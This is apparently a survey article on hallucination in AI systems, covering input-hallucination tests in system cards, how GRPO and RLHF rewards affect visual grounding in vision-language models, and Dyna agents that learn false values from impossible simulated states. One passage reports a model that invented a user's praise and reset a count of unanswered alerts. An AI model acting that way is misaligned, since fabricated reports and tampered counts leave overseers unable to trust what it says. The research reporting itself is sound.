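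Differences between the tests may explain why GPT-5's rate was only 9% in OpenAI's test but high in the Stanford results. OpenAI used questions about charts and ran GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on, while Asadi and colleagues covered 20 kinds of image and tested some models with little or no reasoning. The drop from o3 to GPT-5 on the same OpenAI questions is good evidence that a developer can greatly reduce the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the improvement extends to other images, and GPT-5's report on the missing chest X-ray suggests that it does not fully do so.

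Anthropic tests for a broader category it calls input hallucination. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. In the other, some context is missing. The prompt may contain an unfilled placeholder, name an absent attachment, or refer to a conversation that never took place. Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate of the models compared on both sets. Earlier models often made up tool output. Claude Opus 4.6's rate is inflated because Anthropic selected prompts on which that model tended to fail.

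A missing attachment is similar to a missing image, but the card does not mention images, and it combines attachments with other kinds of missing context. Its result therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 9% or with a Phantom-0 rate.

Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a different method. One model plays the user in simulated scenarios and tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test, and another model scores the transcripts. Over about 4,100 such investigations, Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models. Input hallucination here covers inventing or misrepresenting files, tool outputs and earlier user messages, and again the definition does not mention images. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because every transcript was rated for input hallucination, including many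 in which it was unlikely to arise. A low average therefore does not show how often the model fails when an input is missing.

The same card describes a case from monitored use in which Fable 5.1 was assigned to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count. Anthropic places this in a group of erratic behaviours that appeared in fewer than 0.001% of completions.

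Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, but the audit result should largely apply to Fable 5.1 too, because the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. The result does not cover their successors, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

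## Reinforcement learning as a cause and a remedy in vision-language models

Many recent VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually strengthen this ability with RL post-training. The reward typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Models can answer many benchmark questions without the image, so this reward can reinforce reasoning that describes things the image does not show. Some studies find more hallucination after this kind of training, and others find less. Developers have also used RL with other rewards to reduce hallucination.

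### How a correct answer can reinforce an invented detail

The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average:

A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

R is the response's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, A, is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

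Suppose a photograph shows four bottles on a shelf, one of them half hidden behind a plant. The model answers the question "How many bottles are there?" five times.

| Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bottles in full view and one behind the plant | 4 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Three bottles in full view and one on the floor (invented) | 4 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Three bottles in full view | 3 | 0 | −0.82 |
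| Three bottles in full view and two on the floor (invented) | 5 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Three bottles in full view and one behind the plant | 3 | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The first two responses have the same advantage, which applies to every token, so training makes the second response's invented bottle more likely along with its correct number. The last response describes the picture accurately but ends with the wrong number, so training makes it less likely.

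Whether GRPO encourages invented details depends on how they affect the accuracy of the answer. If they usually lead to wrong answers, the responses that contain them receive below-average rewards and become rarer. The risk of hallucination is greatest when a model can guess the answer from the text alone, because accurate and invented descriptions then receive nearly the same reward.

Rewards of this kind are still in use. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO that receives a reward only when its final answer matches the reference. The CIDEr reward of 2018 scored more of the output, the wording of the whole caption, but still increased hallucination in several models.

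### Reasoning models against their base models

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, with eight reasoning models built from it. On five perception tests, the reasoning models hallucinated more than their base models at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. For example, one reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

Some of the developers used RL alone. Others started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of reasoning, and then applied RL. On four perception tests, the base model scored highest, followed by the RL-only models and then the models trained with both methods.

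This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the developers trained their models on different data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions are observational and cover only one family of base models. Unlike their base models, the reasoning models also write out their reasoning, which can lower accuracy even without further training. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no further training, to reason step by step, and its average accuracy on seven spatial reasoning tests fell from 64.2% to 59.7%.

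Liu and colleagues attribute the extra hallucination to a shift in attention. The reasoning model they examined attended less to the image than its non-reasoning counterpart did, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the words of the instruction. When they made its reasoning longer, attention to the image fell further.

This evidence is correlational. Attention weights at each step add up to 1, so a longer text tends to leave less attention for the image even if the model uses the image equally well. The HaloProbe study showed how a word's position in the text can distort such comparisons.

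### Reasoning length and RH-AUC

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning directly. They cut it off after a fixed number of tokens, extended it by appending the word "Wait", or shifted the model's hidden states in a direction that separates long reasoning from short. Accuracy typically rose with length at first and then fell. Mathematical problems benefited from longer reasoning than perception questions did. Leaving the reasoning section empty lowered accuracy on both kinds of task. Because these are interventions, they are better evidence than the attention maps, although shifting the hidden states may change more than length.

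To score models across lengths, the researchers built RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions from existing tests. At each length, they measured accuracy on the reasoning questions (R) and on the perception questions (H). They rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, sorted the results by R, and calculated the area under the resulting curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) · (Hᵢ + Hᵢ₊₁) / 2

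Suppose a model's reasoning accuracy at three lengths is 40%, 46% and 50%, and its perception accuracy is 60%, 58% and 50%. Rescaling gives 0, 0.6 and 1 for R, and 1, 0.8 and 0 for H. The area is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. A higher value means the model loses less perception accuracy as its reasoning improves.

RH-AUC is a poor indicator of a model's overall accuracy. ThinkLite-VL-7B scored 63.3% on perception and 50.4% on reasoning, well above Ocean-R1-3B's 52.8% and 45.6%, but its RH-AUC was slightly lower (0.52 against 0.53).

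RH-Bench also shows why the ranking of training methods is hard to interpret. The four 7B models trained with RL alone scored 60.3 to 63.3% on perception, while the two with a supervised stage scored 55.7% and 59.2%. But those two wrote the longest reasoning on these questions, averaging 163 and 188 tokens, compared with 90 to 140 for the others. Either the examples they imitated in the supervised stage or the longer reasoning could explain their lower scores.

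### Training with the wrong picture

If RL teaches a model to use images better, training it with useless images should fail. Zhang and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with a framework they call Hallucination-as-Cue. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams, using GRPO with groups of five responses. Besides normal training, they tried three corrupted versions:

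- A blank image replaced every diagram.
- A diagram from another problem replaced the correct one.
- The text lost its conditions and its question, although some diagrams still showed lengths or marked the unknown quantity.

They then tested every model on four mathematics benchmarks with the correct images and text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | 3B average | 7B average | 7B MathVision | 7B MathVerse | 7B MathVista | 7B We-Math |
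|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.72 | 50.89 | 27.70 | 45.20 | 67.00 | 63.68 |
| Normal GRPO | 44.74 | 53.52 | 28.13 | 47.56 | 70.00 | 68.39 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 | 28.39 | 48.86 | 68.50 | 66.84 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 | 27.27 | 49.90 | 71.40 | 68.33 |
| Text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 | 26.81 | 49.39 | 70.10 | 67.76 |

Corrupted training produced about half of the normal improvement for the 3B model and nearly all of it or more for the 7B model. Training the 7B model with random images gave the highest average, but the lead is only 0.7 points and comes from MathVerse and MathVista, so another training run could reverse it. The broader result is more secure, because blank images again gave the 7B model about the same average as normal training with two other training sets (54.8% against 55.3% with one, 52.4% against 51.9% with the other).

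A model can learn from such data because some of its guesses are right. Before training, the 7B model correctly answered 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems when their images were blank. If it had that chance on every problem, 40% of groups of five responses would contain at least one correct answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these correct responses contain sound textual reasoning, which the reward then strengthens.

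The study measures whether the models answer mathematics problems correctly. It does not report how often they invent visual details, so it cannot show whether RL made them hallucinate more or less. A model trained on blank images might get better at algebra and still describe a diagram accurately when given one.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that current RL training makes models rely more on text, but their tests with blank images don't clearly support this. Without the images, the 7B base model's score fell by 21.7 points on average, and the normally trained model's fell by 22.8. For the 3B model, the drop grew from 15.9 points to 18.6. By this measure, images contributed no less after RL, even though most of the 7B model's improvement required no useful images during training.

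### Higher accuracy with worse reasoning

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained by RL on medical images and questions. Each model answered 400 questions with the correct image, with a grey one, and with an image from another question. RL raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, a gain of only about nine questions, but it also made the answers less sensitive to the image. The share that changed when the wrong image replaced the correct one fell from 48.2% to 39.8%.

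An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the picture. The results on PMC-VQA, the source of the RL training questions, are stronger evidence. On 100 questions, accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the correct image, but from 29% to 48% with a grey one. The model had apparently learned mostly to answer from the text. By contrast, accuracy on VQA-RAD rose from 54% to 63% with the correct image and stayed at 44% with a grey one, so the improvement depended on the image.

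Zafar and colleagues also report a "hallucinated visual reasoning rate" of 38 to 43%. It counts responses that make a visual claim but whose answer stays the same when the model is given the wrong image. The claim may be true, so the rate doesn't measure how often descriptions are false.

Kancheti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate examples of spatial reasoning, then applied GRPO with rewards for a correct answer and the required format. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model's reasoning supported "lamp", but it gave the correct answer, "box".

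The finished model also made many false claims about images, which is a different problem from contradiction. A separate VLM judged only 72.7% of its sentences about the image to be accurate. There is no figure for the model before RL, so this does not show that GRPO made its descriptions worse.

### Cases where the same reward helped

Two studies found that models made better use of the image after training that rewarded only the answer. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) reports that GRPO mainly improved perception. The model trained by imitation was more likely than the GRPO model to describe events that had not happened, such as someone hitting a ball from a tee. The GRPO model's reasoning still often did not match its answer, as in Kancheti and colleagues' experiment.

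*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) measured how well models' written explanations agreed with the image. The average score was 61.5% without training, 67.6% after GRPO, and 79.3% after supervised training on written explanations. However, GRPO did better than supervised training on Qwen and worse on Gemma and LLaVA. Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, so their ranking, in which the models with a supervised stage came last, may not apply to other VLMs.

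### LLaVA-RLHF and the facts behind the score

The use of RL specifically against hallucination in VLMs goes back to 2023. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that developers already used for text-only chatbots. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned from examples of conversations about images.
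2. Crowdworkers compared pairs of its responses to 10,000 prompts and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither hallucinated more. A second VLM, the reward model, learned to predict their choices.
3. RL trained the first model to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model in this design is itself a VLM and can miss the same invented details. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it extra factual information, such as five human captions of the photograph, when it scored a response. They also subtracted points for wrong answers to questions with a known answer, and for length, because longer responses tended to contain more hallucinations. They called the resulting model LLaVA-RLHF.

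To test it, they wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions covering eight types of error, including wrong counts, wrong attributes and objects that aren't there. They kept questions on which an earlier LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4, which could not see the images, scored each response from 0 to 6 using a list of the image's contents and a human answer. In a check on two models, its judgment of whether a response hallucinated agreed with human judgment in 94% of cases.

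The 7B model scored 1.8 on MMHal-Bench before RL. Ordinary RLHF with a larger reward model left this score unchanged, but raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, a general test of response quality, from 86.3 to 93.4. Sun and colleagues attribute this to longer responses that the reward model rated higher even though they were no more accurate. With the extra facts and penalties, the MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1 and the LLaVA-Bench score to 94.1. The comparison does not separate their effects. F1 on POPE fell slightly, from 82.7% to 81.5%.

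The improvement had limits. When asked the gender of the person riding a riderless motorcycle, the earlier models answered "man" or "woman". LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image did not provide enough information and that the rider could be either, but it still did not state clearly that there was no rider. Sun and colleagues note that short or evasive responses can score well on MMHal-Bench.

### Rewards for describing the image correctly

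Newer methods score the reasoning as well as the answer. Kancheti and colleagues' version of GRPO, Faithful GRPO, adds three scores:

- **Consistency.** A language model judges whether the reasoning leads to the final answer.
- **Semantic grounding.** A VLM checks each sentence that describes the image, and the score is the share of those sentences that are correct.
- **Spatial grounding.** A program compares the boxes that the model places around objects with boxes from the training data.

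The first two scores count only when the final answer is correct, so a model cannot gain by describing the picture well and answering wrongly. The algorithm calculates a separate advantage for each score and combines them:

A = A_task + λ_C · A_C + λ_S · A_S + λ_G · A_G

Each weight λ rises when the average score in a batch is below its target and falls when the average is above it. The targets were 0.95 for both consistency and semantic grounding, and 0.7 for spatial grounding. In the bottle example, the response with the invented bottle would now have a lower advantage than the accurate one, even though both end with the correct number.

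Starting from the same model as plain GRPO, Faithful GRPO reduced contradictory reasoning from 26.1% to 1.7% of responses and raised average accuracy from 65.2% to 67.2%. It also raised the average share of accurate visual sentences from 72.7% to 86.0%, which still left about one in seven wrong. This improvement in grounding was largest on MindCube, a difficult test of spatial reasoning, where the share rose from 37.3% to 60.1%. GPT-5.4, which was not the training judge, evaluated the final results, so it is less likely that the trained model had merely learned to satisfy that judge.

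A model can also check its own descriptions. In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 47,000 questions to describe the image first, then reason, then answer. To score the description without an outside judge, they gave the same model only the description and the question, and rewarded the description if the model could still answer correctly.

On HallusionBench, the test with edited images, the 7B model's score rose from 51.7% to 68.9%. Training on the same questions with a reward for the answer alone reached 66.6%, so most of the improvement did not require the new reward. The share of responses with a correct answer but an inadequate description was nearly the same with the new reward (9.8%) as without it (10.1%).

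One reason may be that the reward depends on whether a description leads to the correct answer, not on whether it is true. If a model wrongly describes "three bottles on the shelf and one on the floor", it still reaches the correct answer of four and earns the full reward. Kancheti and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence check would catch the error if the judging model interprets the picture correctly.

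*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) proposes an approach for satellite and aerial images. A detector checks the model's first response for hallucinations, the model revises the response, and part of the reward depends on how much more faithful the revision is.

### Repairing the reasoning after training

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, tried to correct already-trained reasoning models. They first compared the models' reasoning with their final captions. When the reasoning mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, the caption usually did too, and when the reasoning was accurate, the caption almost always was. Fang and colleagues treat this as evidence that errors pass from the reasoning to the caption. But a difficult picture could cause errors in both, so the pattern alone doesn't establish that errors in the reasoning cause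 errors in the caption.

Their remedy, C3PO, has two stages. The first removes the 10% of reasoning tokens that a separate program rates as least informative, and trains the model on the shortened text. The second uses preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. To create the better response, a stronger VLM corrects the model's reasoning, and a reference answer replaces the model's answer. The worse responses are the model's original response and two that the researchers induced, one by masking parts of the image and one by telling the model to make things up.

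On 300 COCO images, C3PO lowered the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image for all five models tested. The largest reduction was from 40.7% to 35.3%, for Orsta-R1. The smallest was from 36.7% to 35.0%, for R1-Onevision, a difference of only five captions. Shorter descriptions are unlikely to explain these reductions, because C3PO generally made descriptions more detailed in a separate test. Adversarial POPE accuracy also rose for all five models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

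The first stage alone produced most of the improvement for MM-Eureka (44.0% to 40.7%, and 40.0% with both stages) but made R1-Onevision worse (36.7% to 40.0%). For Orsta-R1, preferences over the whole response mattered more than preferences over the reasoning alone. The share of captions with an absent object was 39.7% without the whole-response preferences and 37.3% without the reasoning preferences. Correcting the final answer therefore seems to matter at least as much as correcting the reasoning.

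### Reward, data or length

The reward is the best-supported influence on the reasoning. When Kancheti and colleagues changed the reward but kept the same starting model, the reasoning became more accurate and more consistent with the answer. Final answers improved much less. Rewards for visual evidence added 2.0 points to accuracy in Kancheti and colleagues' tests and 2.3 points on HallusionBench in Li and colleagues' experiment with a 7B model.

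Differences in training data could explain larger changes in the answers. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, the released Vision-R1, which its developers had trained only on mathematics, scored 32.2% on HallusionBench, while the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 51.7%. Li and colleagues trained their own version on questions about mathematics, science, charts and everyday scenes, and it scored 66.6%. Neither version's reward included a score for visual accuracy.

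The released Vision-R1 had also gone through supervised training on written reasoning, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Training on mathematics also does not always harm perception. In Liu and colleagues' results, MM-R1 scored 60.3% on perception after training on only 6,000 mathematics problems. R1-OneVision scored 55.7% despite 80,000 training examples about perception, but its training included a supervised stage.

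The length of the reasoning is a weaker explanation on its own. In Kancheti and colleagues' tests, reasoning aloud lowered the base Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 4.5 points, so some of the damage can occur without RL. But RL made up the loss in their model trained with plain GRPO, which also reasoned before answering and scored 65.2%, slightly above the base model's 64.2% when answering directly. Liu and colleagues' experiments show that too much reasoning can hurt perception, but the best length depends on the task.

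Most plausibly, the reward largely determines whether the written reasoning matches the image, while the data and any supervised stage have more influence on whether the answers improve. This would explain why studies that count correct answers and studies that check the reasoning reach different conclusions about the same kind of training. A direct test would train one base model with each kind of reward on each kind of data, keep the length of the reasoning equal, and count both invented details and correct answers.

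## Agents that learn false values from imagined states

When an agent practises in a world model, the model's false predictions can distort the values the agent uses to choose actions. Dyna, for example, learns from both real and simulated steps, so errors in the simulated steps can distort its values.

### How Dyna combines real and simulated steps

Dyna agents usually learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After a real step, the agent applies the Q-learning update:

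Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This works like the earlier temporal difference update, except that the value of the next state s′ is the value of its best action a′. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Dyna-Q, the original version, then does the following:

1. It updates the world model with the real step.
2. It picks a state it has visited before and an action.
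3. It uses the model to predict the reward and the next state.
4. It applies the same Q-learning update to this prediction.

The agent can repeat steps 2 to 4 many times before its next real step. These repetitions are called planning.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Richard Sutton, who designed Dyna, expected its model to be wrong often but thought planning would still help if simulated experience took little enough computation. Early Dyna agents worked in small, predictable environments, where the model could be a table of past steps. Later agents instead use a neural network, which generalises from past steps and can predict states that do not exist.

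### The Hallucinated Value Hypothesis

*Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with Borderworld, a grid whose border cells the agent cannot enter. The only reward is 1, for reaching a goal in the centre. A network trained on this grid learns that moving west shifts the agent one cell to the left. Because this is true almost everywhere, the network may also predict that an agent beside the western border will move into it.

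The prediction is off by only one cell, but the update uses the value of a cell the agent can never visit. Real experience never corrects that value directly, so it depends on how the programmer initialised it or on how the value function generalises from other states.

The Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that planning impedes learning when it updates the values of real states towards the values of simulated states. As stated, this is too broad, because Dyna makes the same updates with an accurate model and learns faster as a result. The hypothesis is more plausible if limited to imperfect models, which simulate some states that do not exist.

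### A numerical example

In this hypothetical example, five cells, A to E, form a corridor with a wall to the left of A and the goal to the right of E. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the step size η is 0.5. The correct values of moving right are 0.656 in A, 0.729 in B, 0.81 in C, 0.9 in D and 1 in E.

Moving left from A leaves the agent in A, so its correct value is 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590. But the world model predicts that this move leads to W, an impossible cell inside the wall, where every action still has its initial value of 1. Even if the agent has already learned all the correct values, one planning update on this prediction gives:

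Q(A, left) = 0.590 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.590) = 0.745

| Planning updates on the false step | Q(A, left) | Q(A, right) | Preferred move in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.656 | Right, towards the goal |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.656 | Left, into the wall |
| 2 | 0.823 | 0.656 | Left, into the wall |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.656 | Left, into the wall |
| Many | 0.900 | 0.656 | Left, into the wall |

The error then spreads to B. Once A has a value of 0.9, moving left from B has a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is higher than the 0.729 for moving right, so an agent in B turns back towards the wall. In C, moving left has a value of 0.729, compared with 0.81 for moving right, so the agent still heads for the goal.

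Real experience counteracts the false value, because each time the agent bumps into the wall, it stays in A and the real update lowers Q(A, left) by 5%. Without further planning, and with the other values held fixed, seven bumps would lower it from 0.9 to below 0.656, and the agent would turn right. If the model stays wrong and the agent makes one planning update on the false step after each bump, the value settles at about 0.86 instead. With ten planning updates per bump, it returns almost to 0.9 each time.

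More planning therefore makes this agent's policy worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that in Dyna, a single incorrect transition in the model can reinforce a wrong value many times.

False values can also be too low. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, the later journal paper on this work, that a low value may keep the agent from trying an action. The model then gets no new data about that action, so its error can persist.

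### Four ways to plan

Jafferjee and colleagues compared four variants of Dyna, which differ in the direction of the model and the length of the update. A successor model predicts the next state. A predecessor model predicts the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. A one-step update uses the value of the adjacent state as its target. A multi-step update adds up the rewards along a path and uses only the value of the state at the end.

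| Variant | Value that changes | Value used in the target | Can a real state be updated towards a simulated one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | The latest state on the path | The next simulated state | Yes |
| Multi-step successor | The real state at the start | The simulated state at the end | Yes |
| One-step predecessor | The newly predicted earlier state | The state just after it | Yes, if the path goes back more than one step |
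| Multi-step predecessor | The newly predicted earlier state | The real state at the end | No |

In the corridor, a predecessor model might start from A and wrongly predict that the agent came from W by moving right. The update then moves Q(W, right) towards 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590. This does no harm if the values are stored in a table, because the agent never enters W and so never uses that value.

The danger returns if the model goes back another step and predicts that the agent reached W by moving left from A. The other actions in W still have a value of 1, so a one-step update moves Q(A, left) towards 0.9, the same false target as before. A multi-step update uses A's value instead of W's, giving a target of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.531. This is slightly below the correct value of 0.590, and the agent still prefers moving right.

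An agent that works backwards can still learn false values from model errors. If a predecessor model wrongly predicted that a move led into the goal, as the world model did in the earlier column of squares, the error would raise the value of that move to 1, even though the predicted path ends at a real state.

### Results in Borderworld

For the Borderworld experiment, Jafferjee and colleagues took a perfect model and added false transitions into the border. They also gave every state an initial value of 1. *Chasing Hallucinated Value* (Jafferjee, 2020), a thesis on the same hypothesis, explains that the aim was to mislead the agent as much as possible.

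The experiment's two controls were ordinary Q-learning, which does no planning, and predecessor Dyna limited to one step back, which also never updates a real state towards a simulated one. If the one-step version succeeds, the protection cannot come only from multi-step updates.

The three variants that could update real states towards simulated ones gained some reward early on and then almost none. Q-learning did not fail this way, and multi-step predecessor Dyna and the single-step control both did better than it. After 100,000 steps, the three failing agents had high values in real cells near the border. The only real reward was in the centre, so those values must have come from the border.

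Jafferjee's maps of the values show the error spreading. After 5,000 steps of one-step successor Dyna, the values of interior cells had fallen while those in the border stayed high. By 20,000 steps, the high values had spread to nearby real cells. One-step predecessor Dyna with longer paths briefly outperformed Q-learning but stalled after about 25,000 steps. This delay fits the explanation, because the method's paths have to enter the border and come back out before they can affect a real cell.

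Aminmansour and colleagues repeated the test on a 42 by 42 grid, averaged the results over 30 runs, and gave the planning methods nearly equal numbers of updates. The same three variants did worst. However, they cut off simulated paths at actions that the current policy would not choose, and most of the remaining paths had at most two steps, so the result provides little evidence about whether planning over long backward paths helps.

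When a stricter filter discarded the whole path if it contained such an action, the single-step control moved ahead of multi-step predecessor Dyna at the top of the ranking. However, the single-step methods had made about five times as many updates.

### Results with learned models

The researchers also used three standard benchmarks. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Catcher, it moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, and in Puddleworld it crosses an area where puddles carry penalties. Neural networks learned the environment models, so any errors in them arose naturally.

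In the 2020 paper, the models learned while the agent acted. The three vulnerable variants did worse than Q-learning on all three benchmarks, while multi-step predecessor Dyna and the single-step control did better. On Cartpole, these two reached the best policy in about 5,000 real steps, and Q-learning had not matched their return after 20,000.

Jafferjee's thesis also reports faster learning with multi-step predecessor Dyna. On Puddleworld, the multi-step version came close to the best return after about 2,000 real steps, compared with 4,000 for one-step predecessor Dyna, the next best method. On Catcher, it needed about 32,000 steps to reach a return that the one-step version reached after 50,000.

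The 2024 results fit the hypothesis less neatly. With models trained in advance, multi-step predecessor Dyna did well on all three benchmarks, but there were two notable exceptions to the expected pattern:

- On Cartpole, one-step successor and one-step predecessor Dyna both beat Q-learning, even though they can update real states towards simulated ones. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that one-step updates reinforced the correctly high values of the starting states, in which the pole is already balanced.
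- On Puddleworld, the single-step control did worse than Q-learning, even though it never updates real states towards simulated ones. The researchers attribute this to slow learning without longer paths. This explanation is incomplete, because the agent also makes all the usual Q-learning updates. Its planning updates probably did harm of their own, perhaps through a different kind of model error.

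The researchers also tried updating the pre-trained models every 32 real steps. Multi-step predecessor Dyna again did best on Catcher and Puddleworld, while the methods performed more similarly on Cartpole. Updating the model generally helped successor methods more than predecessor methods, and it made some predecessor methods much worse. One-step successor Dyna did well on Cartpole, but only when it did not extend its simulated paths.

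### Whether impossible states caused the failures

Borderworld is good evidence that impossible states can ruin a policy. The researchers planted a specific error, the agent succeeded when it did not plan, and the false values appeared where the hypothesis predicted. The experiment does not show how common or severe the problem would be with ordinary initial values and natural model errors.

The benchmarks do not isolate the cause in the same way. The studies do not report how many predicted states were impossible or what values those states had. The variants also differed in other ways. Forward and backward models are separate networks that make different errors, and multi-step updates spread reward faster. The results are consistent with the hypothesis, but other model errors could explain part of them.

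A more direct test would correct only the suspect values. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this for a related failure in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and from short rollouts that start at recorded states. Some states can appear only at the last step of a rollout, so the agents use the values of these states as targets for other states but never update them.

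In a simple two-dimensional environment, this ruined learning even though the model was perfect. Values grew without limit, and the agent headed for an arbitrary state at the edge of what its rollouts could reach. Supplying the correct values for the states at that edge solved the problem. These made up only 0.4% of the states during training.

The edge states were real, so impossible states are only one source of this kind of error. The more general cause is a target value that training never corrects. Aminmansour and colleagues similarly extend the term "hallucinated" to the values of real states that the agent rarely visits.

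### How this differs from ordinary overestimation

Q-learning can overestimate values even without a world model. Suppose three actions are each worth 0.5, but the agent's estimates are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The update uses the highest estimate, 0.6, so random errors tend to push values up. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note in *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) that agents normally correct such errors by trying the action and observing what happens.

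In the corridor example, the agent cannot try any action in W. All of W's actions have the same value, so the false target does not come from selecting the highest of several noisy estimates. Averaging those estimates would not change the error, but removing W from the model's predictions would fix it.

The two problems can still combine. In Sims and colleagues' experiments, the policy favoured states whose uncorrected values happened to be too high, and this raised the values of other states. The distinction between them also matters less when an agent learns only from recorded data, because it cannot try new actions even in real states.

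### The costs of a predecessor model

Predicting backwards can be harder than predicting forwards. In the corridor, moving left from B always leads to A, but an agent that has just moved left and is now in A could have come from B or bumped into the wall while already in A. The networks in these studies learned to predict an average, so a predecessor model can also hallucinate states. In this case, the average would be a point between A and B that is not a cell.

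The correct prediction from a predecessor model also depends on the agent's policy. If two states lead to the same next state, the one the agent visits more often is the more likely predecessor, and which one that is can change as the policy improves. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting the initial training data with a fixed policy. They describe how best to define and learn predecessor models as an open question.

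That solution required experience that the learning curves do not include. A trained agent supplied 100,000 steps for the environment model, and another trained network supplied the features from which the new agent learned its values. The 2020 benchmark tests also used features from a trained network. The reported savings in real steps therefore compare agents that benefited from earlier training, and do not show the total experience needed to learn from scratch.

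Updates to impossible states may also affect real ones when both share network weights. Jafferjee found it surprising that such updates did not visibly harm predecessor methods in the thesis experiments. Another option is to keep a forward model and train an evaluator to reject impossible states.

### Larger environments

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested MBPO, a widely used Dyna-style method, on simulated robots. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, it generally did better than SAC, the learning algorithm it builds on, which was run without simulated data. On six of 15 harder tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although SAC did. In the two of those six tasks they examined most closely, increasing the share of simulated data lowered the agent's returns.

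These results resemble the failures in Borderworld, but model errors did not fully explain them. With a perfect model, MBPO began to learn on tasks where it had failed, but it still did not consistently outperform SAC. The learned values were also often far too low rather than too high.

The follow-up study by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, identified two specific causes. One network predicted both the next state and the reward, and because these had different scales, it learned the reward poorly and predicted values close to zero. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made the model less reliable. With both problems fixed, the method beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed. An agent that improves when simulated data is removed therefore may not have been learning from impossible states.

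*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) shows that model errors can also grow as a policy changes. Its Dyna-style agent learned a ten-hero battle game in which teams destroy each other's towers. Of the tower falls that the original world model predicted on its training data, 71% were correct. In 100 real games played by the final policy, only 29% were correct, and the model predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred. Retraining on the policy's newest games raised that share to 52% and lowered the ratio to 1.16. A falsely predicted tower fall may still be a possible state of the game, so this result is evidence about model error in general more than about impossible states.

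## Planning agents that pursue impossible subgoals

World model errors mislead a Dyna agent while it trains. Other agents plan as they act, generating a state to reach next and then heading for it. If that state is impossible, the agent can waste the episode or move into danger. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of agent in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* and trained an additional network to reject impossible states. Zhao's thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the same experiments in more detail.

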